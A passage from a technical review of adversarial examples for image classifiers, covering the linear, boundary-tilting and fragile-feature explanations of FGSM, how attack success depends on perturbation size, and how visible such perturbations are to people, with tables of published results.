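Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, the network and the linear classifier should give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" generated FGSM images on a deep maxout network, kept those the network misclassified, and gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and to a shallow RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network chose it 16.0% of the time. Much of that difference arose because the RBF network was fooled less often. Counting only the images that each classifier also misclassified, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

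If wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, two models would agree by chance about 11% of the time. But some digits look alike, and any two classifiers might confuse a 4 with a 9. The RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that its behaviour also has a strong linear component. Resemblance between digits could explain some of that agreement. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is therefore better evidence for linearity than the 84.6% alone. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

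### Are many inputs enough?

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects to the dimension argument. Adding inputs increases the effect of the perturbation on a linear score, but it can also increase the score itself. If both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, adding inputs does not make the attack more effective.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many inputs, and training a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size. An SVM separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the perturbation needed an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

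The objection holds for enlarged digits, but not for every linear classifier. Enlarging a digit turns each pixel into a patch of similar pixels with similar weights, so the weights stay lined up with the pattern in the image. The score and the attack's effect then both grow in proportion to n, the number of inputs. When the signs of the weights have little to do with the image, most of the contributions to the score cancel. The score's typical size then grows only in proportion to √n, while the attack's effect still grows in proportion to n.

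Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the black half visibly grey and then white, which produces a member of the other class. Linearity and many inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the weights must also respond to something that people don't notice.

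### How straight is the path?

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the input enters a new linear region with a new gradient. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents EXACTLINE, a method that finds every such switch along a straight line between two inputs. It cuts the line wherever a unit in one layer switches, then passes each piece to the next layer and cuts it again.

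They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, following the line from each image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified. If an image and its adversarial example shared a linear region, the line between them would contain no cuts. The lines contained many cuts, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of cuts on the FGSM line to cuts on the random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

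A path can cross many regions while the gradient hardly changes, however, so the number of regions crossed doesn't show how close to linear the network is along that path. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, half of them on, and each active unit contributes one vector to the gradient. Assume these vectors have equal length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random vectors with many entries are. A step that switches ten units off and ten others on crosses 20 boundaries. The gradient changes by about √(20/500), or 20% of its length, but most of that change is perpendicular to the original gradient, so the slope along the original gradient falls by only about 2%.

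Sotoudeh and Thakur accept that the explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also measured how much the gradient changes. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region along the line, weighting each difference by the size of the region. The average difference exceeded 250%.

This is a more serious problem for the linear explanation, because it means the first-order approximation is a poor guide to how much the output changes on the way to the adversarial example. The step may still have pointed the right way. If the percentage is relative to the length of the original gradient, a gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction would also differ by 250%, and FGSM would work even better than predicted. FGSM only needs enough of the gradient's signs to stay the same, which the 250% figure doesn't measure.

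### What theorems say about random networks

Mathematicians have proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights, which is how a network starts before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + a_2\psi(w_2 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

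The network has d inputs and k hidden units with nonlinearity ψ. Each hidden unit has a weight vector w, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and an output weight a, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The input x has Euclidean norm √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in absolute value.

The proof uses the fact that, with high probability, the output f(x) and its gradient both have magnitude about 1, and the gradient barely changes within a distance of x much shorter than √d. A step of constant length along or against the gradient therefore changes the output enough to flip its sign. The step's length relative to the input is about 1/√d, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is about 1/388, apart from a constant factor.

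The proof for ReLUs also explains how a path can cross many regions and stay nearly straight. For a step of length 1, the chance that any particular unit switches is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln d}{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

which is about 1.3% when d is 150,528. In a layer of 20 million units, this bound allows an average of about 250,000 switches. Yet nearly 99% of the units, and so most of the gradient, stay as they were.

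The ReLU theorem requires the number of hidden units, k, to exceed the number of inputs, d, by a factor that grows with log² d, but to stay below roughly an exponential of a small power of d. In experiments with 10,000 random cases per setting, one step of limited size flipped the sign of the output in every case when d and k were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

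*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves the result for any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is far narrower than the others. But it also shows that when the depth grows as a power of the number of inputs, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so no small step changes its answer.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of nonlinearities. They could do this because their proof only requires the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

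All three papers analyse a step along the gradient under an L2 limit, not a step along its sign. The difference is probably small here. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network is close to a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. For such a gradient, a sign step has √(2/π), or about 80%, of the first-order effect of a gradient step with the same L2 length.

These theorems also separate the question of whether adversarial examples exist from whether an attacker can find them. Montanari and Wu describe older proofs of existence, which show that if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each class covers a fair share of it, nearly every input lies close to the boundary between classes, however complicated that boundary is. But these proofs don't show which direction leads across the boundary, and random directions almost always fail. An attacker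 can use the gradient at the input to find such a direction because the network is nearly linear, so the gradient still applies at the end of the step.

The main gap is that Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones. Montanari and Wu cite a result that trained two-layer ReLU networks are not robust, but it assumes at most about √d training examples. For MNIST, that limit is about 28 images, whereas the training set has 60,000.

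### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin proposed another explanation for why the boundary lies so close to the data. Natural images fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. Training fixes where the boundary cuts through the sheet but hardly constrains its angle to the sheet. If the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, it still separates the training images, but a short step off the sheet crosses it.

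The mathematics of tilt was worked out for linear classifiers, using the nearest-centroid classifier as the reference. This classifier assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Another classifier's tilt is the angle δ between its weights and those of the reference. If the other classifier's boundary passes midway between the two average images, its distance from each is proportional to cos δ and approaches zero as δ approaches 90°.

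Tilting the decision boundary barely reduces accuracy if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. In one example, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

The experiment used linear SVMs on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularisation, which penalises large weights. The angle between the SVM's weights and the centroid classifier's grew from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to about 83° with the weakest. At 83°, the boundary is about an eighth as far from the class averages as it would be at 0°. The weakly regularised SVMs overfitted, with training error falling towards zero while test error rose. The perturbations that fooled them were faint and looked like random noise, much like the one that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon.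 At the regularisation level with the lowest test error, the weights still had a smoother pattern and the adversarial examples were weaker.

A linear model can have strong or weak adversarial examples depending on how it was trained, and linearity alone doesn't predict this difference. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a nonlinear form of tilting, caused by overfitting, also affects deep networks, but they did not test this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

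The evidence on overfitting does not favour Tanay and Griffin's view. Goodfellow and colleagues report that dropout (switching off random units during training) and pretraining gave no significant protection. Tanay and Griffin reply that nobody yet knew how to regularise a deep network effectively. But even for their linear SVMs, regularisation stopped working as a remedy after a standard rescaling of the pixels, although test accuracy stayed high.

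### Fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the data contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that training a classifier only for accuracy favors using them. It rejects the idea that the perturbations exploit a mistake in training.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

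$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\eta}\; y\, f(x + \eta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature (they call it "non-robust") is useful but not robustly useful.

To test whether such features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose a wrong class, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry a perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

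| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the network could not have learned anything from them that applied to normal pictures.

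The lowest scores in the table are the most persuasive. When the wrong class is random, a little information about visible shapes can leak into the labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. When every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs cats, but the new network was still right 43.7% of the time.

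In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features by altering the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

Fragile features would also explain why independently trained networks share adversarial examples, because networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns. But they don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some with perturbations from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the fragile patterns are useful features.

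### Where linearity stops explaining

The linear, tilted-boundary and fragile-feature accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest, and Montanari and Wu say explicitly that fragile features are compatible with near-linearity. Let s(x) be the logit of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. If s is linear near the image, the sign step changes the label once

$$\epsilon > \frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_1}$$

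Local linearity explains why this formula is roughly right. It therefore also explains why one gradient is enough to find the error, and why larger values of ε along the same line keep causing errors. It doesn't explain why the right-hand side is so small for photographs. Boundary tilting and fragile features are two proposed reasons why a network responds so strongly to changes that people can't see, which would make the right-hand side small.

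Near-linearity alone doesn't make a network easy to attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same straight lines than normally trained ones. A network can be very close to linear around an image and still be robust if the slope is gentle. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear classifier, can represent functions that stay almost constant around each training image. Ordinary training doesn't push the network toward such functions.

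## How large must the perturbation be to cause a mistake?

If a network were exactly linear around an image, doubling ε would double how much the sign step reduces the correct class's lead over each rival. Suppose the correct class is cat, its logit is 1 above dog's and 2 above fox's, and each pixel level of perturbation cuts the lead over dog by 0.5 and the lead over fox by 0.25. Dog overtakes cat at ε = 2, and fox would overtake cat only at ε = 8, so the smallest ε that causes a mistake is 2.

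Each image has its own such threshold, and under the linear prediction, the success rate at a given ε is the share of images whose threshold is below ε. Measurements match this prediction when ε is very small but diverge from it well before ε reaches the values most papers use.

### Below one pixel level

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much accuracy FGSM takes away at each ε. On ImageNet, for ε below 0.2 of a pixel level, the loss of accuracy followed a power law:

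$$\text{accuracy lost} \approx A\,\epsilon^{B}, \qquad B \text{ between } 0.9 \text{ and } 1.1$$

An exponent of 1 means that the loss is proportional to ε. Linear classifiers, small networks on MNIST and a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 gave similar exponents, and so did a network trained on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels.

Their explanation rests on the gap between a model's two highest logits for an image. When the gap is small, the number of images with a gap below a given value is roughly proportional to that value. If 5% of images have a gap below 0.1, about 10% have a gap below 0.2. Doubling ε doubles the gap that the attack can overcome, so about twice as many images change label. The same pattern appears when the logits are independent random numbers, which would explain why such different models behave alike.

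Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are common because the top class often has only a narrow lead over the runner-up, not because networks are deep or have many inputs. This explains the exponent B but not the constant A, which depends on how fast a perturbation narrows the lead. The number of inputs can still affect A.

The constant in the power law is large. At ε = 0.2, every ImageNet model tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy. If the loss kept growing in proportion to ε, it would reduce a clean accuracy of 78% to zero somewhere between ε = 0.6 and ε = 1.6, so the power law has to break down at around one pixel level.

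Most attackers could not use an ε of 0.2, however, because saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds a value of 100.2 back to 100. Rounding removes any ε below 0.5 and turns an ε of 1.8 into 2, so the smallest perturbation an attacker can store in a file is one level. If the classifier shrinks a large photograph before processing it, it averages neighbouring pixels, and whole-level changes to some of them can produce fractional changes in the input. The results at ε = 0.2 apply directly to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers into the network.

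### The plateau on ImageNet

Above one level, a larger ε helps FGSM surprisingly little. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and reported a top-1 error (the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong) of about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32. The table gives accuracies from their tests of FGSM and the one-step least-likely-class method on separately trained copies of the network.

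| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 29.5% |

These figures include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Among the images it classifies correctly, FGSM causes mistakes on about 47% at ε = 2 and about 52% at ε = 16, an increase of about five percentage points for an ε eight times as large.

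The least-likely-class method causes fewer mistakes at ε = 16 than at ε = 8. The test set has 50,000 images, so the difference of 2.3 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The network must have classified at least 1,150 images correctly at ε = 16 that it got wrong at ε = 8.

FGSM is more successful than the least-likely-class method at very small ε, but the least-likely-class method is ahead by ε = 2. Cubuk and colleagues found that, for very small ε on ImageNet, the least-likely-class method's success rate grows roughly as ε², so halving ε cuts it to about a quarter, while FGSM's success rate only halves. FGSM does better at this scale because it pushes mainly towards the runner-up class, which is the easiest to reach with a tiny step.

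In their other paper, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM with ε up to 128. Accuracy stayed roughly level until ε = 32 and then slowly fell to almost zero. But a change of 128 levels turns a mid-grey pixel black or white, and people can't recognise the pictures either, so we learn little about the classifier from errors at that size.

### Why a longer step stops helping

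As the input moves away from the original image, the gradient changes, and some of the signs chosen at the start become wrong. While most signs are still right, moving further keeps narrowing the correct class's lead. Once only about half are right, moving further has hardly more effect than random noise, and if fewer than half are right, it widens the lead again.

A made-up example shows how this affects the success rate. Suppose two images both start with a lead of 3, which at first shrinks by 2 per pixel level. A linear approximation predicts that both labels change at ε = 1.5. With some curvature, the lead becomes 3 − 2ε + 0.25ε² for image A and 3 − 2ε + 0.4ε² for image B.

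| ε | Linear prediction | Lead, image A | Lead, image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −7 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 7 | −11 | 1.25 | 8.6 |

The attack on image A works only between ε = 2 and ε = 6. The attack on image B never works, although the linear approximation is the same for both images. In a large collection, as ε grows, some images become misclassified, others are classified correctly again, and some are never misclassified, so the success rate can level off well below 100%.

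Cubuk and colleagues checked the linear prediction against the true threshold for every MNIST test image, using the L2 version of the attack. The two agreed closely for images with small thresholds and less well for the rest. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM's perturbations with those of a seven-step attack while fine-tuning vision models to resist attacks, and the two diverged as ε grew. An attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can correct its direction, and on ImageNet such attacks do better than FGSM at the same ε.

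### Finding the smallest ε for one image

Because the direction is fixed, an attacker can look for an image's threshold by computing the gradient's signs once and then trying larger and larger values of ε until the label changes. Each trial takes only one forward pass. Foolbox implements FGSM this way. According to its *Gradient-based attacks* page, the user supplies either a list of step sizes or the number of sizes to try up to a maximum.

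A binary search would need fewer trials but can miss the smallest ε that works. For image A, a search between 0 and 16 would start at 8, where the model predicts the correct label, and move up to 12, away from the range where the attack works. Trying increasing values in order is safer, as long as the spacing is finer than that range. The result is the smallest successful ε along only one direction. A smaller perturbation in another direction may also fool the model, so the search gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest mistake.

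A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger ε, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 8. FGSM can do worse because it always uses the full ε. If measured accuracy rises with ε, then either the attack has missed adversarial examples or the rise is sampling noise. More elaborate attacks can miss them too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack was used on classifiers of ballot images, and for some networks accuracy did not fall steadily as ε rose. Accuracy fell steadily for every network when the attack maximised a different loss instead of cross-entropy.

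Training on FGSM examples can produce an extreme version of this. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full FGSM length during training. Longer steps did more damage until catastrophic overfitting, when the network suddenly lost its resistance to multi-step attacks, after which shorter steps did more. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) likewise found that the loss peaked in the middle of the budget, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes models that resist the largest perturbation but not a smaller one. Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε, so they drew a new value between 0 and 16 for each training example.

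A test at a single ε can mislead. Cubuk and colleagues found that at ε = 0.2 an ordinary network, NASNet-A, lost less accuracy than two networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. At larger values of ε, however, such training gave clear protection.

### Measurements on newer models

Networks other than Inception v3 also show the plateau. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM at six values of ε on two standard networks, the convolutional ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The test images came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

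| ε | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 86.5% |
| 6 | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| 8 | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 82.8% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 82.3% |

ResNet50 becomes slightly more accurate as the perturbation grows from 4 to 12 levels. The transformer keeps losing accuracy, but more and more slowly. Accuracy is much higher than in the 2016 tests, probably in part because the ten classes are so dissimilar. This doesn't mean the networks are robust, since an iterative version of FGSM cut the accuracy of both below 5% at ε = 8.

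FGSM does far more harm on CIFAR-10. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026), an ε of 0.06, or about 15 levels, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.0% to 18.7%. The height of the plateau evidently varies a great deal with the data and the model.

With a stronger attack, there may be no plateau. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, to test ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and on photographs of 200 bird species.

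| Model and data | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 70.90% | 14.42% | 1.82% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ResNet50, birds | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DenseNet121, birds | 76.88% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

For the bird classifiers, the smallest change an image file can record (ε = 1) is enough to make almost every prediction wrong. So when FGSM fails on an image at ε = 8, the image may still have an adversarial example at ε = 1. The perturbation size needed to cause a mistake depends on the attack as well as the model.

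Results are less clear for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two of them with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative relative of FGSM, on 500 questions each. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 87.4% correct to 80.4% at ε = 2, 76.8% at ε = 16 and 51.4% at ε = 255. Llama 3.2 Vision fell from 42.8% to 36.2% at ε = 2 and 33.0% at ε = 8, but scored 37.4% at ε = 128.

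The rise at the end is hard to interpret because the margin of error is 3 to 4 points. Llama's starting score was also far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up. At ε = 255 the attacker can replace the picture entirely, yet LLaVA still got half the answers right. Either the attack was far from the best possible or many of the questions can be answered without seeing the picture. The scoring was also lenient, since it accepted any answer that contained a correct one. The small drops are therefore weak evidence that these models are robust.

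### Customary budgets

Researchers have settled on different values of ε for different datasets.

| Dataset | Input values per image | Usual ε, in pixel levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 64 to 77 (0.25 to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4 in current robustness rankings, up to 16 in early work |

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes an ε of 8/255 as common for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses models trained and ranked on ImageNet at 4/255. The attack library Torchattacks sets FGSM's ε to 8/255 by default, whatever the dataset.

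Attacks on MNIST can use a large budget because the digits stay readable after a moderate shift in grey. The smaller budget for ImageNet fits the argument that small changes add up over many inputs, since an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests at ε = 1, the CIFAR-10 network kept 43% of its original accuracy, while the ResNet50 trained on full-sized bird photographs kept 0.2%.

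Image size can't be the whole reason, though. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, yet the same type of network kept only 20% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its classes are more finely divided, so the correct class probably outscores the others by a smaller margin, which an attack can overcome more easily.

The perturbation budget ε also has to suit the models being compared. On the bird photographs at ε = 8, none of the networks that Redgrave and Czajka trained to resist attacks scored above 8%, which makes it hard to tell a better defence from a worse one. At ε = 4, the same networks scored from about 10% to 27%.

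## How large can the perturbation be before people see it?

FGSM covers a picture in fine coloured speckle. It moves the red, green and blue values of every pixel up or down by ε, so at ε = 8 a sky-blue pixel (120, 170, 220) might become (128, 162, 228). If an identical pixel beside it shifts the opposite way in each colour, to (112, 178, 212), the two now differ by 16 levels per colour, twice ε. Iterative attacks tend to leave finer noise, because many of their changes are smaller than ε.

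### The strength of the noise

Engineers often express the strength of noise as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. A higher PSNR means fainter noise. The formula compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Because FGSM moves almost every value by the full ε, the MSE is about ε², and the formula simplifies to

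$$\text{PSNR} \approx 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\epsilon}$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 42 decibels at ε = 2, 36 at ε = 4, 30 at ε = 8 and 24 at ε = 16. Each doubling of ε lowers it by 6 decibels. The ratio is a little higher for pictures with large black or white areas, where clipping keeps some pixel values from changing.

The only property of the picture that the simplified formula uses is its range of values, so a clear sky and a lawn get the same PSNR at the same ε, although people see the noise much more easily in the sky.

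### Sky and grass

Strong local contrast hides small additional changes, an effect known as contrast masking. The perturbation is therefore harder to see in grass, which is full of edges, than in a clear sky. People are also less sensitive to small differences in very dark and very bright areas.

Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022), in *Active Image Indexing*, use a model of both effects to estimate the just noticeable difference at each pixel, meaning the smallest change that a viewer would see there. The masking term M depends on C, the strength of the edges around the pixel:

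$$M = 0.115 \times \frac{16\,C^{2.4}}{C^2 + 26^2}$$

The model adds M to a brightness term L and subtracts a correction because the two effects overlap:

$$H = L + M - 0.3\,\min(L, M)$$

In a grey picture with a brightness of 150, L is about 3.5. In a perfectly smooth sky, C and M are zero, so the just noticeable difference H is 3.5 levels. In grass of the same brightness with an edge strength of 100, M is about 10.9 and H is about 13. By this estimate, a change of 8 levels is more than twice the just noticeable difference in the sky, but too small to notice in the grass.

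In colour images, the model allows about five times as much change in blue as in green, because blue contributes less to perceived brightness. FGSM changes both by the same amount.

### A change of 23 levels that is harder to see than one of 4

Fernandez and colleagues wanted to alter photographs before publication so that a search engine could later recognise edited copies. They computed the alterations much as an attacker would, using the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels. They compared the same photograph altered under two different limits.

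| Limit on the change | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every value | 4 levels | 36.4 dB | 0.91 | Noise visible in flat areas such as sea and sky |
| Set by the visibility model | 23 levels | 34.4 dB | 0.94 | Much less visible |

The second alteration is nearly six times as large as the first in L∞ norm. Its PSNR is only slightly worse, because few values change by anywhere near 23 levels. The root mean square change is 4.9 levels, against 3.9 for the first. Fernandez and colleagues compared the two by eye on a single photograph, but it is a clear case in which the L∞ norm ranks alterations in the wrong order of visibility.

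They also altered 10,000 pictures with the visibility model at a lower strength. The largest change in each picture averaged 14.5 levels, but the average PSNR was 43.8 decibels, which FGSM would reach only at an ε of about 1.6. An L∞ limit of 8 would rule out most of these faint alterations but allow FGSM noise that is far stronger overall.

### Two measures closer to human vision

The structural similarity index (SSIM) ranks the two altered photographs correctly. It compares two pictures through small matching windows and averages the results, and identical pictures score 1. For a window x and its altered version x′, the score is

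$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance of the two windows. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit pictures, prevent division by very small numbers.

FGSM noise at ε = 8 adds a variance of 64 to a window, if the noise is unrelated to the picture and leaves the average brightness unchanged. In a patch of sky with a variance of 4, the SSIM score falls to (8 + 58.5)/(4 + 68 + 58.5), or 0.51. In a patch of grass with a variance of 900, it falls only to 0.97. SSIM therefore captures some of the masking that PSNR misses.

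Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) instead measures how differently a neural network responds to two pictures. It is a distance, so a lower value means more similar pictures. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define it as

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

To compute φ, they run a picture through a network and record the activations at several layers. They scale the activations at each position to length 1, then divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate. The original version of LPIPS also weights the activations using a dataset of human judgements.

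Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with people's judgements of seven kinds of attack. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet as the network, and even an untrained network gave distances that matched the judgements better than the L2 norm did. Fernandez and colleagues found that, for very faint changes, LPIPS captured masking less well than their handcrafted model.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report both measures for pictures altered to fool detectors of AI-generated images. They used ten steps of PGD on 24,000 pictures at each ε.

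| ε | Average LPIPS (0 is identical) | Average SSIM (1 is identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible. They argue that a low LPIPS supports a claim of low measured distortion but doesn't establish that people can't see the change. This caution is sensible, especially since many papers call a perturbation imperceptible based only on its ε. FGSM would probably score worse on LPIPS than PGD at the same ε, because it moves more of the values to the limit.

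### What people notice

*Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) gives the only estimate made specifically for FGSM noise, which is also the roughest. Luo and colleagues looked through a few hundred altered ImageNet pictures and estimated that the noise becomes visible at about 15 levels. For the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues, the largest change could reach about 100 levels before the noise became visible in almost every picture. That method concentrates its changes on the object, so it changes few values by much. The threshold was about 15 for both methods when measured by the average size of the change per pixel.

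Studies with more viewers found that people notice smaller changes. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*) showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, each an original and its altered version. The participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying and 3 if the difference was annoying. The average rating was 1.14 at ε = 1, 1.15 at ε = 2, 1.44 at ε = 4, 1.96 at ε = 8, 2.54 at ε = 16 and 2.86 at ε = 32.

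Assuming that these ratings follow a normal distribution, Shah and colleagues estimate that a person has a 17% chance of seeing the change at ε = 4 and a 48% chance at ε = 8. These figures are probably too low, because they match a calculation that counts only ratings above 2 as visible, and a rating of 2 already means that the person saw a difference.

The averages give safer limits on the share of ratings that were 2 or 3. An average of 1.44 means that the share was between 22% and 44%. At ε = 8 it was between 48% and 96%, and at ε = 16 it was at least 77%.

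Laidlaw and colleagues used a harder task. They showed participants one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another picture for a second, then asked whether the two pictures were the same. For L∞ attacks, participants answered "different" for 7% of pairs at ε = 2, 11% at ε = 4 and 39% at ε = 8. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs. If they gave that answer equally often when they missed a real change, they noticed the change in about 3%, 7% and 36% of pairs. The attacks targeted networks trained to resist them, so the noise may not look like FGSM noise from an ordinary network.

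In the largest of these studies by number of participants, Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds in five versions, one clean and the others altered at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The participants had to say whether each picture had been perturbed. They spotted over 80% of the altered pictures at ε = 8 and most at ε = 4, but did poorly at ε = 2. They almost always missed the changes at ε = 1, so they can't have reached 80% by calling everything perturbed.

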